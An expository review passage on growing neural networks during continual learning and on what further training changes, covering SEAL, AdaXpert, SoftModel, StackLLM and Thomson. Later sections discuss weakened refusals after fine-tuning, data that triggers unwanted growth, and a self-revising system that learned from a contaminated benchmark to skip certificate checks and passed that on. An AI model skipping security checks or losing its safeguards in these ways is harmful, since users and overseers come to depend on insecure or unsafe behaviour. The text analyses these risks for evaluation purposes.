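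Gambella and Roveri's description doesn't specify whether L<sub>t−1</sub> is the loss before or after the model trained on the previous batch. Models usually do better on data they have just trained on, so if L<sub>t−1</sub> is measured after training, the new loss will normally be higher and the model will expand almost every time. If it is measured before training, the rule tests whether the model is still improving on fresh data. But improvement also slows when a model has learned nearly everything there is to learn from the data. A fall in loss from 0.10 to 0.09 is an improvement of only 10%, so the model would expand even if a larger network could do no better.

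Once the rule triggers an expansion, SEAL enlarges the last expandable part of the network by increasing its depth, width or filter size. The new parts start with weights from a large pretrained network that contains many smaller ones. SEAL then trains the enlarged model on the new data, with distillation from the old model.

On CIFAR-10 split into five batches, SEAL reached 95.4% accuracy, against 93.2% for plain training on the same stream and 94.9% for training on all the data at once. But it forgot slightly more than plain training did, with an average drop of 1.8 points against 1.4. On CIFAR-100 it was more accurate than plain training (83.9% against 81.3%) and forgot less (a drop of 4.8 points against 7.7). SEAL also searches for a good architecture first, so these gains can't be attributed to the timing of growth. Gambella and Roveri's tables do not show how often the rule triggered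 an expansion or how SEAL would have performed if it had expanded at every batch.

### A trigger based on accuracy

AdaXpert splits the decision in two. A drop in accuracy determines whether the network changes, and the distance between the old and new data influences how large the change is. Let D<sub>t</sub> be all the data collected so far, including the new batch, and let Φ be the accuracy of the current model. The rule computes

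$$H_t = \Phi(D_{t-1}) - \Phi(D_t)$$

and changes the architecture if H<sub>t</sub> exceeds a threshold. Niu and colleagues tested the rule by giving a model two kinds of new data. Altered copies of old images produced an H of 0.65 points, and adapting the architecture raised accuracy by only 0.14 points. Images the model had not seen before produced an H of 7.76 points, and adapting the architecture added 1.04. Most of the improvement with the new images came from having more data, since the old architecture also rose from 64.9% to 72.5%.

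Because D<sub>t</sub> includes all the earlier data, whether the rule triggers a change depends on how the new data are divided up. Suppose a model gets 90% of 10,000 images right, and 10,000 harder images arrive, of which it gets 60% right. Its overall accuracy falls to 75%, so H is 15 points, and a threshold of 5 points would trigger a change. If the same images arrive in ten lots of 1,000, the first lot lowers accuracy from 90% to 87.3%, and each later lot lowers it by less. H never exceeds 2.7 points, so the network never changes, although its accuracy also ends at 75%.

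AdaXpert decides how much to change a network using the Wasserstein distance d between the network's internal representations of the old and new data. This distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. A second network proposes new architectures and learns from a reward equal to the gain in accuracy minus λ/d times the increase in compute, where λ is a constant. For example, if a larger network gains 1 point of accuracy and the compute penalty is 2 points when d is 1, the reward is −1. When d is 4, the penalty falls to 0.5 points and the reward rises to +0.5. AdaXpert therefore allows more growth when the data have changed more. It can also remove layers. Because it retrains the chosen network on all the accumulated data, its results don't measure forgetting.

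### SoftModel: growing while in use

SEAL and AdaXpert decide when to change the network but don't check afterwards whether the change was worth keeping. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) adds such a check to a network that keeps learning and growing while it is in use. The paper is an August 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher.

SoftModel detects units whose weight updates cancel out. It keeps running averages of each unit's updates and of their sizes, and computes one minus the ratio of the first average's magnitude to the second. Updates of +1, −1, +1, −1 average to zero but have an average size of 1, so the result is 1, while steady updates of +1 give 0. Xie interprets a high value as a sign that the data are pushing the unit's weights in conflicting directions and that the network needs more capacity there. New units start with outgoing weights of zero, as in OpenAI's surgery.

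Xie first tried to test each expansion before adopting it. The test compared the enlarged network, after a short trial, with an unexpanded network given the same extra training. In one set of trials the difference was 0.009 ± 0.017, too small to tell from zero, whereas the long-run benefit of extra capacity was about 0.1. The benefit appears too slowly for a short trial to detect.

The later version therefore keeps the old network in service and trains an enlarged copy beside it on the same data. At up to three checkpoints, an audit compares the two on recent examples that neither has trained on. The copy replaces the old network at the first checkpoint where it scores higher. The old network then continues in the background for a while so that the system can restore it if the replacement turns out worse.

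Xie used this procedure in the main size experiment. The task was to classify sequences of tokens, and new classes kept arriving until there were about 400. A growing network and a fixed one both started with 12,020 parameters, not counting the output layer, and trained on the same stream of about 600,000 examples. The growing network became 4.6 to 4.9 times larger over 15 to 19 accepted expansions. Xie repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

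| Seed | Final size | Overtook the fixed network after | Size at that point | Final accuracy, grown | Final accuracy, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57,247 | 200,000 examples | 27,411 | 26.1% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 58,015 | Did not | – | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 54,943 | 350,000 examples | 35,288 | 22.2% | 26.5% |
| 3 | 54,943 | 550,000 examples | 51,358 | 37.2% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 58,399 | 50,000 examples | 17,614 | 17.9% | 7.6% |

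Xie counts four of five seeds as successes, though the grown network had the better final score on only three. Seed 2 is one of the four even though its network finished behind, because rules set beforehand exclude scores taken soon after an expansion. In the last comparison that counted, it led by about 50% to 32%. Someone using the system would also have to use the network soon after it expands.

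The fixed network was the size at which the growing network started, so the experiment shows that a larger network eventually did better than a smaller one. The growing network needed a median of about 2.6 times as many parameters as the fixed network before it did better. Xie didn't include a network that had about 57,000 parameters from the start. Two of the other experiments did include networks that started at full size. These networks beat the grown network on three of five seeds in a similar classification task and had a lower median error (1.83 against 1.88) in a prediction task, in line with what Caccia and colleagues found.

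Xie also concludes that the network's size followed demand, but the evidence is weak. In an earlier round, with classes arriving much faster, the network started with 5,020 parameters and accepted 15 to 20 expansions, almost the same number as in the slower round. Since the system trains one candidate at a time, it can accept only about one expansion per 30,000 to 40,000 examples, so the procedure's speed may have determined the rate of growth more than the data did. The earlier round also failed its accuracy test, as the grown network overtook the fixed one on only two of five seeds.

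These networks are tiny. The smallest version of LOIRE had more than 2,000 times as many parameters as the starting network. The size experiment used synthetic data. Five seeds are too few for a statistical test, and Xie doesn't claim one. The code is public, and Xie reports that runs with the same seed give identical results, but no one else seems to have published a replication.

### What the audit can miss

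The audit checks that the new version scores higher than the old one on the most recent held-out examples. It does not check older material, and Xie does not claim to limit forgetting. A version that had lost an old skill could pass if the recent examples didn't test that skill.

Whether an expansion appears to help also depends on the measure. In one round, the audit used cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the network gives to the right answer, while the final test counted exact answers. Several expansions passed the audit but lowered the test score. A later check could have restored the old version, but it also used cross-entropy and didn't detect the harm. In another experiment, the network accepted one expansion that helped for about 8,000 examples, with a test score of 0.57 against 0.47 for an unexpanded network. Its score then fell as more classes arrived, ending at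 0.37 against 0.57 for the unexpanded network.

A network can also expand when it doesn't need to. On a public weather dataset where the pattern didn't change, an early version of the system accepted eight expansions, and all eight made predictions worse. With the later procedure, the network accepted one expansion in each of five seeds, and four of those expansions did not make predictions worse.

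A useless expansion can also pass by chance. If an enlarged copy is exactly as good as the old network, it will score higher in about half of comparisons. With three independent comparisons, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The real checkpoints are related, so the true figure is probably lower, but the test is still lenient. Xie acknowledges that repeated tests on the same small sample will eventually accept a candidate because of noise, and suggests requiring a minimum margin and limiting how often the system can use each sample.

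### Inspecting the trigger and the acceptance test

With an automatic trigger, incoming data can change a model's size without anyone deciding at the time that it should. The developer chooses the trigger's threshold, measure and data beforehand, so a safety reviewer who wants to know why a model grew has to examine those choices.

The review should cover how data reach the trigger. AdaXpert's rule can produce different decisions for the same images depending on batch size, so a reviewer could replay one dataset in batches of several sizes and see whether the decisions change. Anyone who can add data to the stream may also be able to make the model grow. Under SEAL's rule, for example, a batch of mislabelled examples would raise the loss and count as a reason to expand. SoftModel's audit would probably reject a network that had learned from bad labels, but Xie notes that the audit's guarantee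 does not hold if the held-out examples are corrupted.

The acceptance test needs the closest look because it determines which version people use. None of these systems tests for refusals or dangerous abilities, so SoftModel's audit would pass an expansion that made a language model more accurate but less likely to refuse. A developer could add a rule that blocks any version that does worse on safety tests. SoftModel's design suits this rule because the old network stays in service while the candidate trains. But with 15 to 19 replacements in one run, the safety tests would need fresh questions to avoid the problem of repeated use.

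SoftModel already has some of the controls. A person sets a maximum number of parameters, and the system refuses and logs any expansion beyond it. It also logs every accepted and rejected version with its scores. This record matters more if software operates the system. Xie had Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, teach a small model through a tool interface. The gate rejected a version taught with nonsense, which scored 0.44 against 1.0 for the version in use. Xie has not yet tested a language model that decides when to expand the network.

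The code that applies the acceptance test can also fail. In one of Xie's runs, a second expansion passed while the system was still checking the first, and overwrote the saved copy the system would have restored. A network that had stopped working went into service, with an error of 11.38, compared with 0.65 for the corrected code.

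## StackLLM: what a grown model keeps and loses in later fine-tuning

SoftModel's audit compares an enlarged network with the old one around the time of the switch. Developers usually fine-tune a language model after it reaches its final size, and the way it grew might affect how much it then forgets. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (Süalp and Rezaei, 2025) tests this on StackLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model that grew to that size early in pretraining, and on a matching model that had its full size from the start.

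Both models have the same number of parameters when fine-tuning begins, and neither gains any afterwards. The experiment can therefore show only whether growth during pretraining makes a model's skills harder to overwrite, not whether extra parameters protect old skills.

### Four copies of a shallow model

StackLLM comes from *Stacking Your Transformers*, in which Wenyu Du and colleagues grew models to save compute on a fixed dataset. They trained an 8-layer model on 10 billion tokens, stacked four copies of it to make 32 layers, and continued training on the same dataset. Training the shallow model took about as much compute as training the full one on 2.5 billion tokens, and their comparison includes that compute. The grown model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the same loss that the ungrown model reached with 300 billion. Du and colleagues call this a 54.6% speedup, because 300 divided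 by 194 is about 1.546. The grown model used about 35% less compute.

As with LongCat's model, the loss jumps right after stacking and then recovers. In LOIRE, stacking the copies on top did far more damage than putting each copy beside its original. But when Du and colleagues grew a model from 8 layers to 24, the two placements did equally well at first, and copies placed beside their originals fell behind as training continued. Timing may explain the difference. LOIRE's last expansion came at the end of a long sequence, with only one new domain and a little replay left to train on, while Du and colleagues stacked their models near the start, with nearly all of the data still to come.

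Stacking copies of an untrained model gave no advantage over ordinary training, but stacking after just one billion tokens of training gave a clear speedup. In tests with a model of 1.1 billion parameters, stacking gave a speedup of 49.1%, while all four methods of widening the model were slower than training from scratch. The speedup can shrink in a long run. For a stacked model with 410 million parameters, it fell from 53.1% at 400 billion tokens to 31.0% at 700 billion.

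### Three tasks in a row

Süalp and Rezaei took their method from *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023), which found forgetting in many kinds of language model during continual fine-tuning. They trained both 7-billion-parameter models, without replay, first to rewrite Wikipedia text in simpler language, then to reply with empathy to someone describing a feeling, and finally to write a question that a given text would answer.

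Before the first task and after each of the three, Süalp and Rezaei tested general abilities that the tasks did not teach. They used MMLU for domain knowledge, six benchmarks for reasoning, and RACE, a set of exam passages with multiple-choice questions, for reading comprehension. Their forgetting score for a category is

$$FG = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0^e - R_m^e}{R_0^e}\times 100,$$

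where E is the set of benchmarks in the category, N is the number of fine-tuning tasks, R<sub>0</sub><sup>e</sup> is the score on benchmark e before fine-tuning, and R<sub>m</sub><sup>e</sup> is the score after task m. A higher value means more forgetting, and a negative value means the scores rose on average.

On reading comprehension, for example, the ungrown model started at 37.1% and scored 32.5%, 34.2% and 31.4% after the three tasks. It lost 12.4%, 7.8% and 15.4% of its original score, an average of 11.9%.

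| Average score | Model | Before | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Grown | 24.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 26.4% | −7.8 |
| | Ungrown | 25.3% | 25.4% | 26.2% | 26.1% | −2.8 |
| Reasoning | Grown | 50.5% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 45.3% | 7.3 |
| | Ungrown | 48.6% | 43.7% | 43.3% | 44.1% | 8.2 |
| Reading comprehension | Grown | 36.7% | 34.9% | 34.2% | 33.7% | 6.8 |
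| | Ungrown | 37.1% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 31.4% | 11.9 |

By this measure, the grown model forgot less in reasoning (7.3 against 8.2) and reading comprehension (6.8 against 11.9). Süalp and Rezaei call the improvement modest.

On reasoning, the grown model had lost 5.2 points by the end of the third task and the ungrown one 4.5, so the grown model's lead had narrowed from 1.9 points to 1.2. The grown model still has the lower forgetting score because the formula averages over all three checkpoints, and that model had lost less after the first two tasks.

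The reading result is more convincing. RACE questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and only the part of a score above that reflects ability. By the end of fine-tuning, the ungrown model had lost almost half of its score above 25%, and the grown model had lost about a quarter. But the two models had identical scores after the second task.

The domain knowledge scores are of little use because every average in the table lies between 24.6% and 27.4%, and guessing on MMLU gives 25%. Neither model showed any domain knowledge to begin with, though Süalp and Rezaei write that both strengthened it. The grown model's forgetting score of −7.8 looks like a large gain, but it comes from changes of one to three points in what may be guesses. Süalp and Rezaei acknowledge that their MMLU results differ greatly from those of the study they were reproducing, possibly because the two teams ran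 the test differently.

### One pair of models

Süalp and Rezaei fine-tuned each of the two models once, on one sequence of tasks in one order, and report no error bars. Repeating the fine-tuning would not fully solve the problem, because Du and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, as they considered repeated pretraining too expensive. Two ungrown models pretrained with different random seeds might also differ in how much they forget, and nobody has measured by how much.

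Chance seems to affect these scores. The ungrown model's reading score rose by 1.7 points after the second task and fell by 2.8 after the third, and the final gap between the two models is only 2.3 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of about one third has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone.

Both models also overfitted. Their loss on held-out examples rose after the first pass through the data, but Süalp and Rezaei kept the version from the end of the third pass to match the earlier study. They added a learning-rate schedule and weight decay only for the last task. Stopping sooner might reduce forgetting in both models and change the gap between them. The number of GPUs and the batch sizes also changed between tasks, but this should not favour either model because the listed settings are the same for both within each task.

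The grown model had lower training and validation losses than its twin on nearly all the new tasks, so its reduced forgetting, unlike SparseGrow's, was not simply a result of learning less.

A more serious problem is that the grown model started fine-tuning from better pretraining. Both models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the grown one had matched its twin's final loss after 194 billion. It is unclear how this would affect the result. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), lower pretraining loss alone did not lead to less forgetting. Models pretrained with an optimiser that favours weights where small changes do little harm had similar or worse pretraining loss, yet had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models at different learning rates until all had the same loss on English, then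 fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. The models pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less English. So a model's training history can affect forgetting even when the loss is the same. This makes an effect of stacking plausible, but there are many other possible explanations.

Two experiments that need little compute would help. One would fine-tune the grown model from a checkpoint at about 194 billion tokens, where its loss matches the finished twin's. The other would use a test from the sharpness paper, which estimates how vulnerable a model is to later training by adding random noise to its weights and measuring how much the pretraining loss rises. Both finished 7-billion-parameter models are public, so anyone with enough hardware could run the second test.

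### Later work on stacking

No later study seems to have repeated the StackLLM comparison. The nearest work tests whether stacking improves pretraining, and its results are less encouraging. *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (Singh, Band and Adeli, 2026) compared several methods at two model sizes, using the same compute for each method. At about 1 billion parameters, ordinary training averaged 37.4% on five benchmarks. A model that gained randomly initialised layers in stages averaged 34.2%, and one that gained copied layers averaged 33.6%. Growth did better than ordinary training only when the training text also went from easier to harder as the model grew, which raised the average to 39.1%.

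Du and colleagues also found that adding random new layers was slower than training from scratch and that gradual stacking was worse than stacking all at once, so this result does not refute theirs. The budget was also tiny, equal to 2.5 billion tokens at full size, less text than Du and colleagues gave their shallow model before stacking it. But the result does show that the advantage of stacking depends on the recipe, so any effect on forgetting may too.

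Singh and colleagues came closer to testing for forgetting when they moved a growing model from web text to Python code. With eight attempts per problem, the growing model solved 6.7% of a set of programming problems, compared with 3.6% for a fixed-size model trained on the same data in mixed order. But the comparison covers only programming, so it does not measure how much general ability the growing model kept.

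### The stereotypes that stayed

Süalp and Rezaei's fourth category was bias, which they measured with CrowS-Pairs. Each pair in this benchmark has one sentence that expresses a stereotype about a group, such as a religion or nationality. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives that sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

| Preference for the stereotyping sentence | Before | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
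|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grown | 60.7% | 62.3% | 60.1% | 61.3% |
| Ungrown | 63.4% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The ungrown model's preference fell by 7.6 points, while the grown model's barely changed. Of that drop, 6.9 points came during the first task, text simplification, although Süalp and Rezaei describe the ungrown model as becoming more neutral with each task. They leave the cause to future research.

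If growth during pretraining does make a model resist forgetting, this is what one would expect. Resistance to forgetting does not distinguish between what a developer wants to keep and what they would like to lose, so an unwanted behaviour can persist along with useful skills. This matters for safety because a high retention score on ability tests could accompany equally good retention of a harmful tendency. (The opposite also happens, when fine-tuning removes refusals that a developer wanted to keep.)

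StackLLM is weak support for this idea because it compares only one pair of models, with no repeated runs and a single test of bias. The ungrown model's score may also have fallen because of general damage to the model rather than a loss of prejudice, since a model that assigned probabilities at random would score 50%.

The lower score also does not show that the ungrown model lost the stereotypes. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of these expansions. The models soon produced almost none of the other half. But when a removed expansion appeared in the input, they still treated it as equivalent to the ones they used, and this ability declined only after orders of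 magnitude more training.

The time until the behaviour disappears is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the representations decay is inversely proportional to its square, so halving the rate would double the first and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between losing a behaviour and losing its representations in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. They warn that safety fine-tuning may suppress a behaviour without removing what supports it. The ungrown StackLLM twin may likewise have stopped expressing some of its stereotypes without losing them. Brief retraining, which Zheng and colleagues used to recover lost answers, could test this.

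### Better evidence from image classifiers

Experiments that deliberately planted a bias give stronger evidence that retention preserves it. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained fixed-size image classifiers on two tasks in turn and controlled how biased each task's data were. In one dataset, up to 99% of a class's training images were either all in greyscale or all in colour, so the classifier could learn colour as a shortcut. They measured the bias by changing only the colour of images the classifier had labelled correctly and counting how many it then got wrong.

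When the first task was biased and the second was not, the bias carried over into the second task. Methods designed to prevent forgetting mostly carried over more bias than plain fine-tuning did, and the amount increased as they gave more weight to stability. With plain fine-tuning, colour bias persisted, but a gender bias in photographs of faces did not.

The same stability helped when the order was reversed, with a clean first task and a biased second one. Plain fine-tuning spread the new bias to the old task the most, and freezing the model spread it the least. Strong retention protects whatever the model learned first. The condition of the base model is therefore especially important to a developer enlarging a frozen base, because a harmful tendency already in it is likely to survive, while good behaviour has some protection from later bad data.

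Lee, Jung and Moon reduced the bias separately, by retraining only the classifier's last layer on a small stored set of examples balanced across classes and groups. This always reduced the bias and lowered accuracy only slightly, if at all. However, balancing the examples requires labels for the feature behind the bias, so a developer has to know which unwanted behaviour to look for.

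## Thomson: comparing a continually trained model with its starting point

A developer who does not know which behaviour further training might change has to compare the new model with the old one on many tests. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thomson*. They work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news services, and wanted to show that an organisation can build a competitive model by continuing to train one whose weights are public. They started from Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters that its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

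Thomson is the same size as the model it started from. The team updated all the original model's weights and describes no expansion. One of their steps also averages two versions of the model weight by weight, which is possible only if both have the same shape. Thomson therefore shows what further training alone can do to a large model's behaviour.

### Four kinds of training

| Stage | Purpose | Compute (operations) |
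|---|---|---|
| Value realignment | Change how the model handles contested political topics | 5.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Continued pretraining | Teach it from 200 billion tokens of text | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Preference training, two rounds | Shape its answers and restore weakened skills | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | Improve legal work, research and citations | 2.0 × 10²³ |

For the realignment, the team collected prompts that brought out the behaviour they wanted to remove, along with neutral prompts on the same range of topics. They averaged the model's internal activations over each set and took the difference between the averages as a direction v. They then edited the weight matrices W that write into the model's main signal:

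$$W' = W + b\,(v^{\top}W), \qquad v^{\top}b = -\lambda, \qquad \text{so that} \quad v^{\top}W' = (1-\lambda)\,v^{\top}W.$$

If λ is 1, the edited part of the model no longer writes anything along v. The usual choice, b = −λv, spreads the correction over the coordinates in proportion to v. The team shifted the correction towards coordinates where a small change has little effect on the model's predictions. They estimated these effects on prompts covering safety, tool use, several languages and general ability. For the same reduction in unwanted answers, their edit changed the predictions 51% to 80% less than the usual edit, measured by KL divergence.

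They then trained the edited model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They named the realigned model Snowdon.

The text for continued pretraining came in three roughly equal parts: the company's own documents, rewritten versions of them, and general text for replay. Even with this much replay, the training eroded skills that the original model had gained from its instruction training. The team recovered most of them by merging, which takes a weighted average of the model before and after this stage:

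$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = a\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}}.$$

In the two-weight network, merging only divides the error between the old example and the new one. The weights were (1, 1) before the new example and (3, 1) after it. Merging them halfway gives (2, 1), which answers 3 for the old example and 2 for the new one, so both answers are wrong by 1. A large network is not linear in its weights, and Thomson's later stages trained it further, so merging can do better there. Chen, Parker and colleagues found that long training at a high learning rate, followed by a merge that kept only a small share of the new weights, ended with better legal work and general ability than gentler training. Low learning rates, short runs and LoRA protected the old skills but reduced the new learning by about as much.

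The team avoided a separate stage of ordinary supervised fine-tuning because it caused rapid forgetting, even on broad data. Hou and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to cause less forgetting than training on previously collected examples.

### Measuring from the input checkpoint

Chen, Parker and colleagues argue that an evaluation of a continually trained model has to measure what changed from its starting checkpoint, including abilities that the training did not target. Their starting model was already strong, so a high final score could mostly reflect abilities it had before the training. Training can also weaken abilities that the tests for the target field do not measure.

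During training, the team tracked changes with CapTrack, a collection of existing benchmarks cut to about 10–15% of their examples to allow frequent testing. The final evaluation used fuller tests, though some benchmarks appear in both sets. The table shows some of the final scores.

| Score (%) | Qwen3.5 (start) | Snowdon (realigned) | Thomson (final) | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey legal agent benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | +15.1 |
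| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | +22.3 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 | +5.8 |
| Maths | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 | −0.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 | −2.5 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | −4.0 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | +45.8 |
| Adversarial safety test | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 | −2.5 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | −6.4 |
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 | +5.5 |

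Thomson improved on its starting model in 20 of 25 test categories, including all ten legal ones. This is a strong result for a final training run that the team estimates cost less than $450,000 in GPU time. The other five categories declined. Robustness fell further than coding, although the team describes coding as the only domain with mild forgetting.

The gain on long documents may not reflect a new ability either. Nearly all of it appeared after the realignment, which did not train the model to read long documents. A change in how the model formats its answers, or some difference in the test runs, seems more likely.

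The original model, Qwen3.5, could also have made up about nine-tenths of Thomson's advantage on four groups of tests without further training. Its average rose by 6.1 points to 71.2 when it wrote three answers to each question and combined them in a fourth call. Thomson scored 71.9 with one call per question. A tester who asks each version for only one answer can therefore conclude that training added an ability when it only made an existing one easier to use.

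### A safety loss that mostly reversed

The adversarial safety test contains 11,167 prompts in seven risk categories, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and to extract private information. The team fixed the prompts in advance and tested every model on the same ones. The failure rate rose from 4.1% for the original model to 21.2% for Snowdon, then fell to 6.6% for Thomson, which is still about 1.6 times the original model's rate.

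The realignment may have weakened refusals because it taught the model to engage with topics it used to avoid. When the team generated examples of good answers for the realignment, they discarded any that refused, deflected or stayed vague. The later preference training included safety examples, which probably helped restore the score, but no experiment isolates their effect.

The team's own checks during the realignment gave little warning. On CapTrack, general ability stayed within a point of its starting value, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. It is unclear whether the drop in refusals refers to the large model or to the smaller one the team built from Qwen3.6-35B. It fits the smaller one better, since that model's adversarial score fell by only 1.5 points at this stage, from 89.2% to 87.7%, while the large model's fell by 17.1. The team ran these checks with step-by-step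 reasoning switched off, but had it on for the final comparison.

The language model GLM-5.2 wrote about two-thirds of the test's basic prompts and graded all the answers, and nobody checked its grades against human judgement. The test also includes XSTest, which partly measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model can fail by refusing too much as well as too little. A consistent bias in the grader would partly cancel out in comparisons between versions of the same model, so the changes in scores are more reliable than the scores themselves.

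### Why the averages rose

Thomson's average over its three safety and values tests rose from 71.4% to 83.6% because its political neutrality score rose 45.8 points, while the other two scores fell. The gain in political neutrality also accounts for about a third of the rise in the overall average, which covers 24 categories. The overall average leaves out the adversarial test because the team could not run it fairly on commercial competitors.

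Robustness is itself an average of two tests. The first checks whether a model notices that a legal question lacks essential facts, and Thomson improved on it from 52.7% to 57.9%. The second checks whether a model resists when a user tells it to draft an argument that relies on an overruled court decision. If the two tests count equally, the published figures imply that the score on the second was about 81% for the original model, 33% for Snowdon and 63% for Thomson. Thomson's fall of 18 points on the second test therefore appears in the table as a fall of 6.4 points in robustness, and does not show up at all in the safety average.

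The overall average can be misleading. Snowdon's was 0.6 points higher than the original model's, even though Snowdon failed the adversarial test five times as often.

### Counting the answers that changed

Even a separate score for each behaviour can miss changes that cancel out. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposed framework for evaluating language models in use, suggest counting the requests on which two versions behave differently. Let g<sub>t</sub>(x) be the kind of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The drift between two consecutive versions is

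$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right].$$

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts through both versions, and the first refuses 400. The updated version answers 6 of those 400 and refuses 6 prompts that the first answered. The refusal rate is still 40%, but drift is 12 out of 1,000, or 1.2%. If the 6 new answers explain how to make a weapon and the 6 new refusals concern cooking, the update has made the model more dangerous and less useful.

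If a share a of prompts switches from refusal to answer and a share b switches from answer to refusal, the refusal rate changes by b − a and drift is a + b. Drift is therefore at least as large as the change in the refusal rate, and it can be much larger.

The same arithmetic limits how much Thomson's safety behaviour could have changed. Its adversarial score fell from 95.9% to 93.4%. If the score is a simple pass rate, at least 2.5% of the prompts, or about 280, had a different result. The maximum is 10.7%, or about 1,195 prompts, which would mean that Thomson passed every prompt the original had failed (4.1%) and that all of its own failures (6.6%) were new. The team could calculate the exact number because all versions answered the same prompts, but they report only the scores.

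Drift has limits too, some of which Abbas and colleagues point out. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so someone has to inspect the prompts whose outcomes changed. Drift also misses a change in content when the kind of outcome stays the same, as when both versions answer a chemistry question but only the second gives a correct recipe for a poison. They therefore recommend scoring correctness as well, and testing each update on new prompts as well as a permanent set. Their paper is conceptual and includes no measurements.

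Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can answer a prompt in one run and refuse it in the next. A tester needs to run the old version twice and measure the drift between the two runs. If that drift is 1%, a drift of 1.2% after an update is little evidence that the update changed the model's behavior.

### Safety loss in other kinds of further training

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data are benign. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding alongside newer work in which systems that learn from accumulated experience also become less safe. Thomson's realignment is a related case, because it aimed to improve the model's values but weakened its defences against harmful requests. The ten-example attack of Zheng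 and colleagues was far more damaging, but its training examples were chosen to remove refusals.

An update can also add an unsafe behaviour that later updates do not remove. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system in which one program revises both another program and its own method of revision. The researchers gave it a contaminated benchmark whose tasks used self-signed security certificates, which a program would normally reject. The system then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark.

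Thomson's safety loss mostly reversed during later training, while this one persisted, perhaps because the later stages rewarded different things. Thomson's preference training included examples of safe behaviour, whereas a clean benchmark does not necessarily penalise skipping a security check. A developer can't assume that further training will reverse an earlier loss unless the training data or the tests cover that behaviour.

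Hou and colleagues conclude from research on forgetting after pretraining that developers should measure forgetting over the whole sequence of training stages, since each stage can undo what an earlier one established. Thomson's results support this, but they also show the value of testing the intermediate models. Comparing only the first and last models would have shown a 2.5-point drop in the adversarial score and missed the much larger drop in Snowdon, which the team describes as a complete model that others could use directly.

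### Gradual and abrupt change

Chen, Parker and colleagues write that forgetting in large models tends to be a slow erosion of particular abilities and is rarely an abrupt collapse. That matches Thomson's coding score, which fell by three points and then by one, but not the safety results, where one short stage raised the failure rate fivefold. The realignment used about 0.1% as much compute as all the later stages together. The published figure seems to count only one of the 201 trials in the search for the best edit, but even if every trial used as much compute, the share would be about 2%. Training compute was therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed, which matters for rules that use compute to decide when a developer must test a model again.

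Evidence from inside models points to slower change. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked refusal circuits, the sets of components that produce refusals, during safety training of the base version of Llama-3-8B. The circuits changed gradually over the first several checkpoints. After several steps, their similarity to the base model's circuit was about 0.60, on a scale where identical circuits score 1. The paper also found that several different circuits could produce refusals in the same model, with only some components in common.

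This evidence comes from a model that was learning to refuse, and it describes the model's components more than its behaviour. Components and behaviour can change at different speeds. If a refusal and an answer were nearly tied, a small shift in the components can flip the outcome on many prompts at once, as with the token scores in SCALE. The components can also change a great deal with no visible effect if one circuit weakens while another still works.

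A model can also lose abilities when it moves from one training stage to the next. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B as it learned three unrelated tasks in turn (tool use, finance questions, and biology), testing it on all three throughout. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. Self-distillation, in which the model from the previous stage serves as teacher, was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting values.

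GEPA's collapse happened without any change to the model's weights. A safety test run only when a model's weights change would therefore miss some abrupt changes, since a developer can replace a model's instructions at any time.

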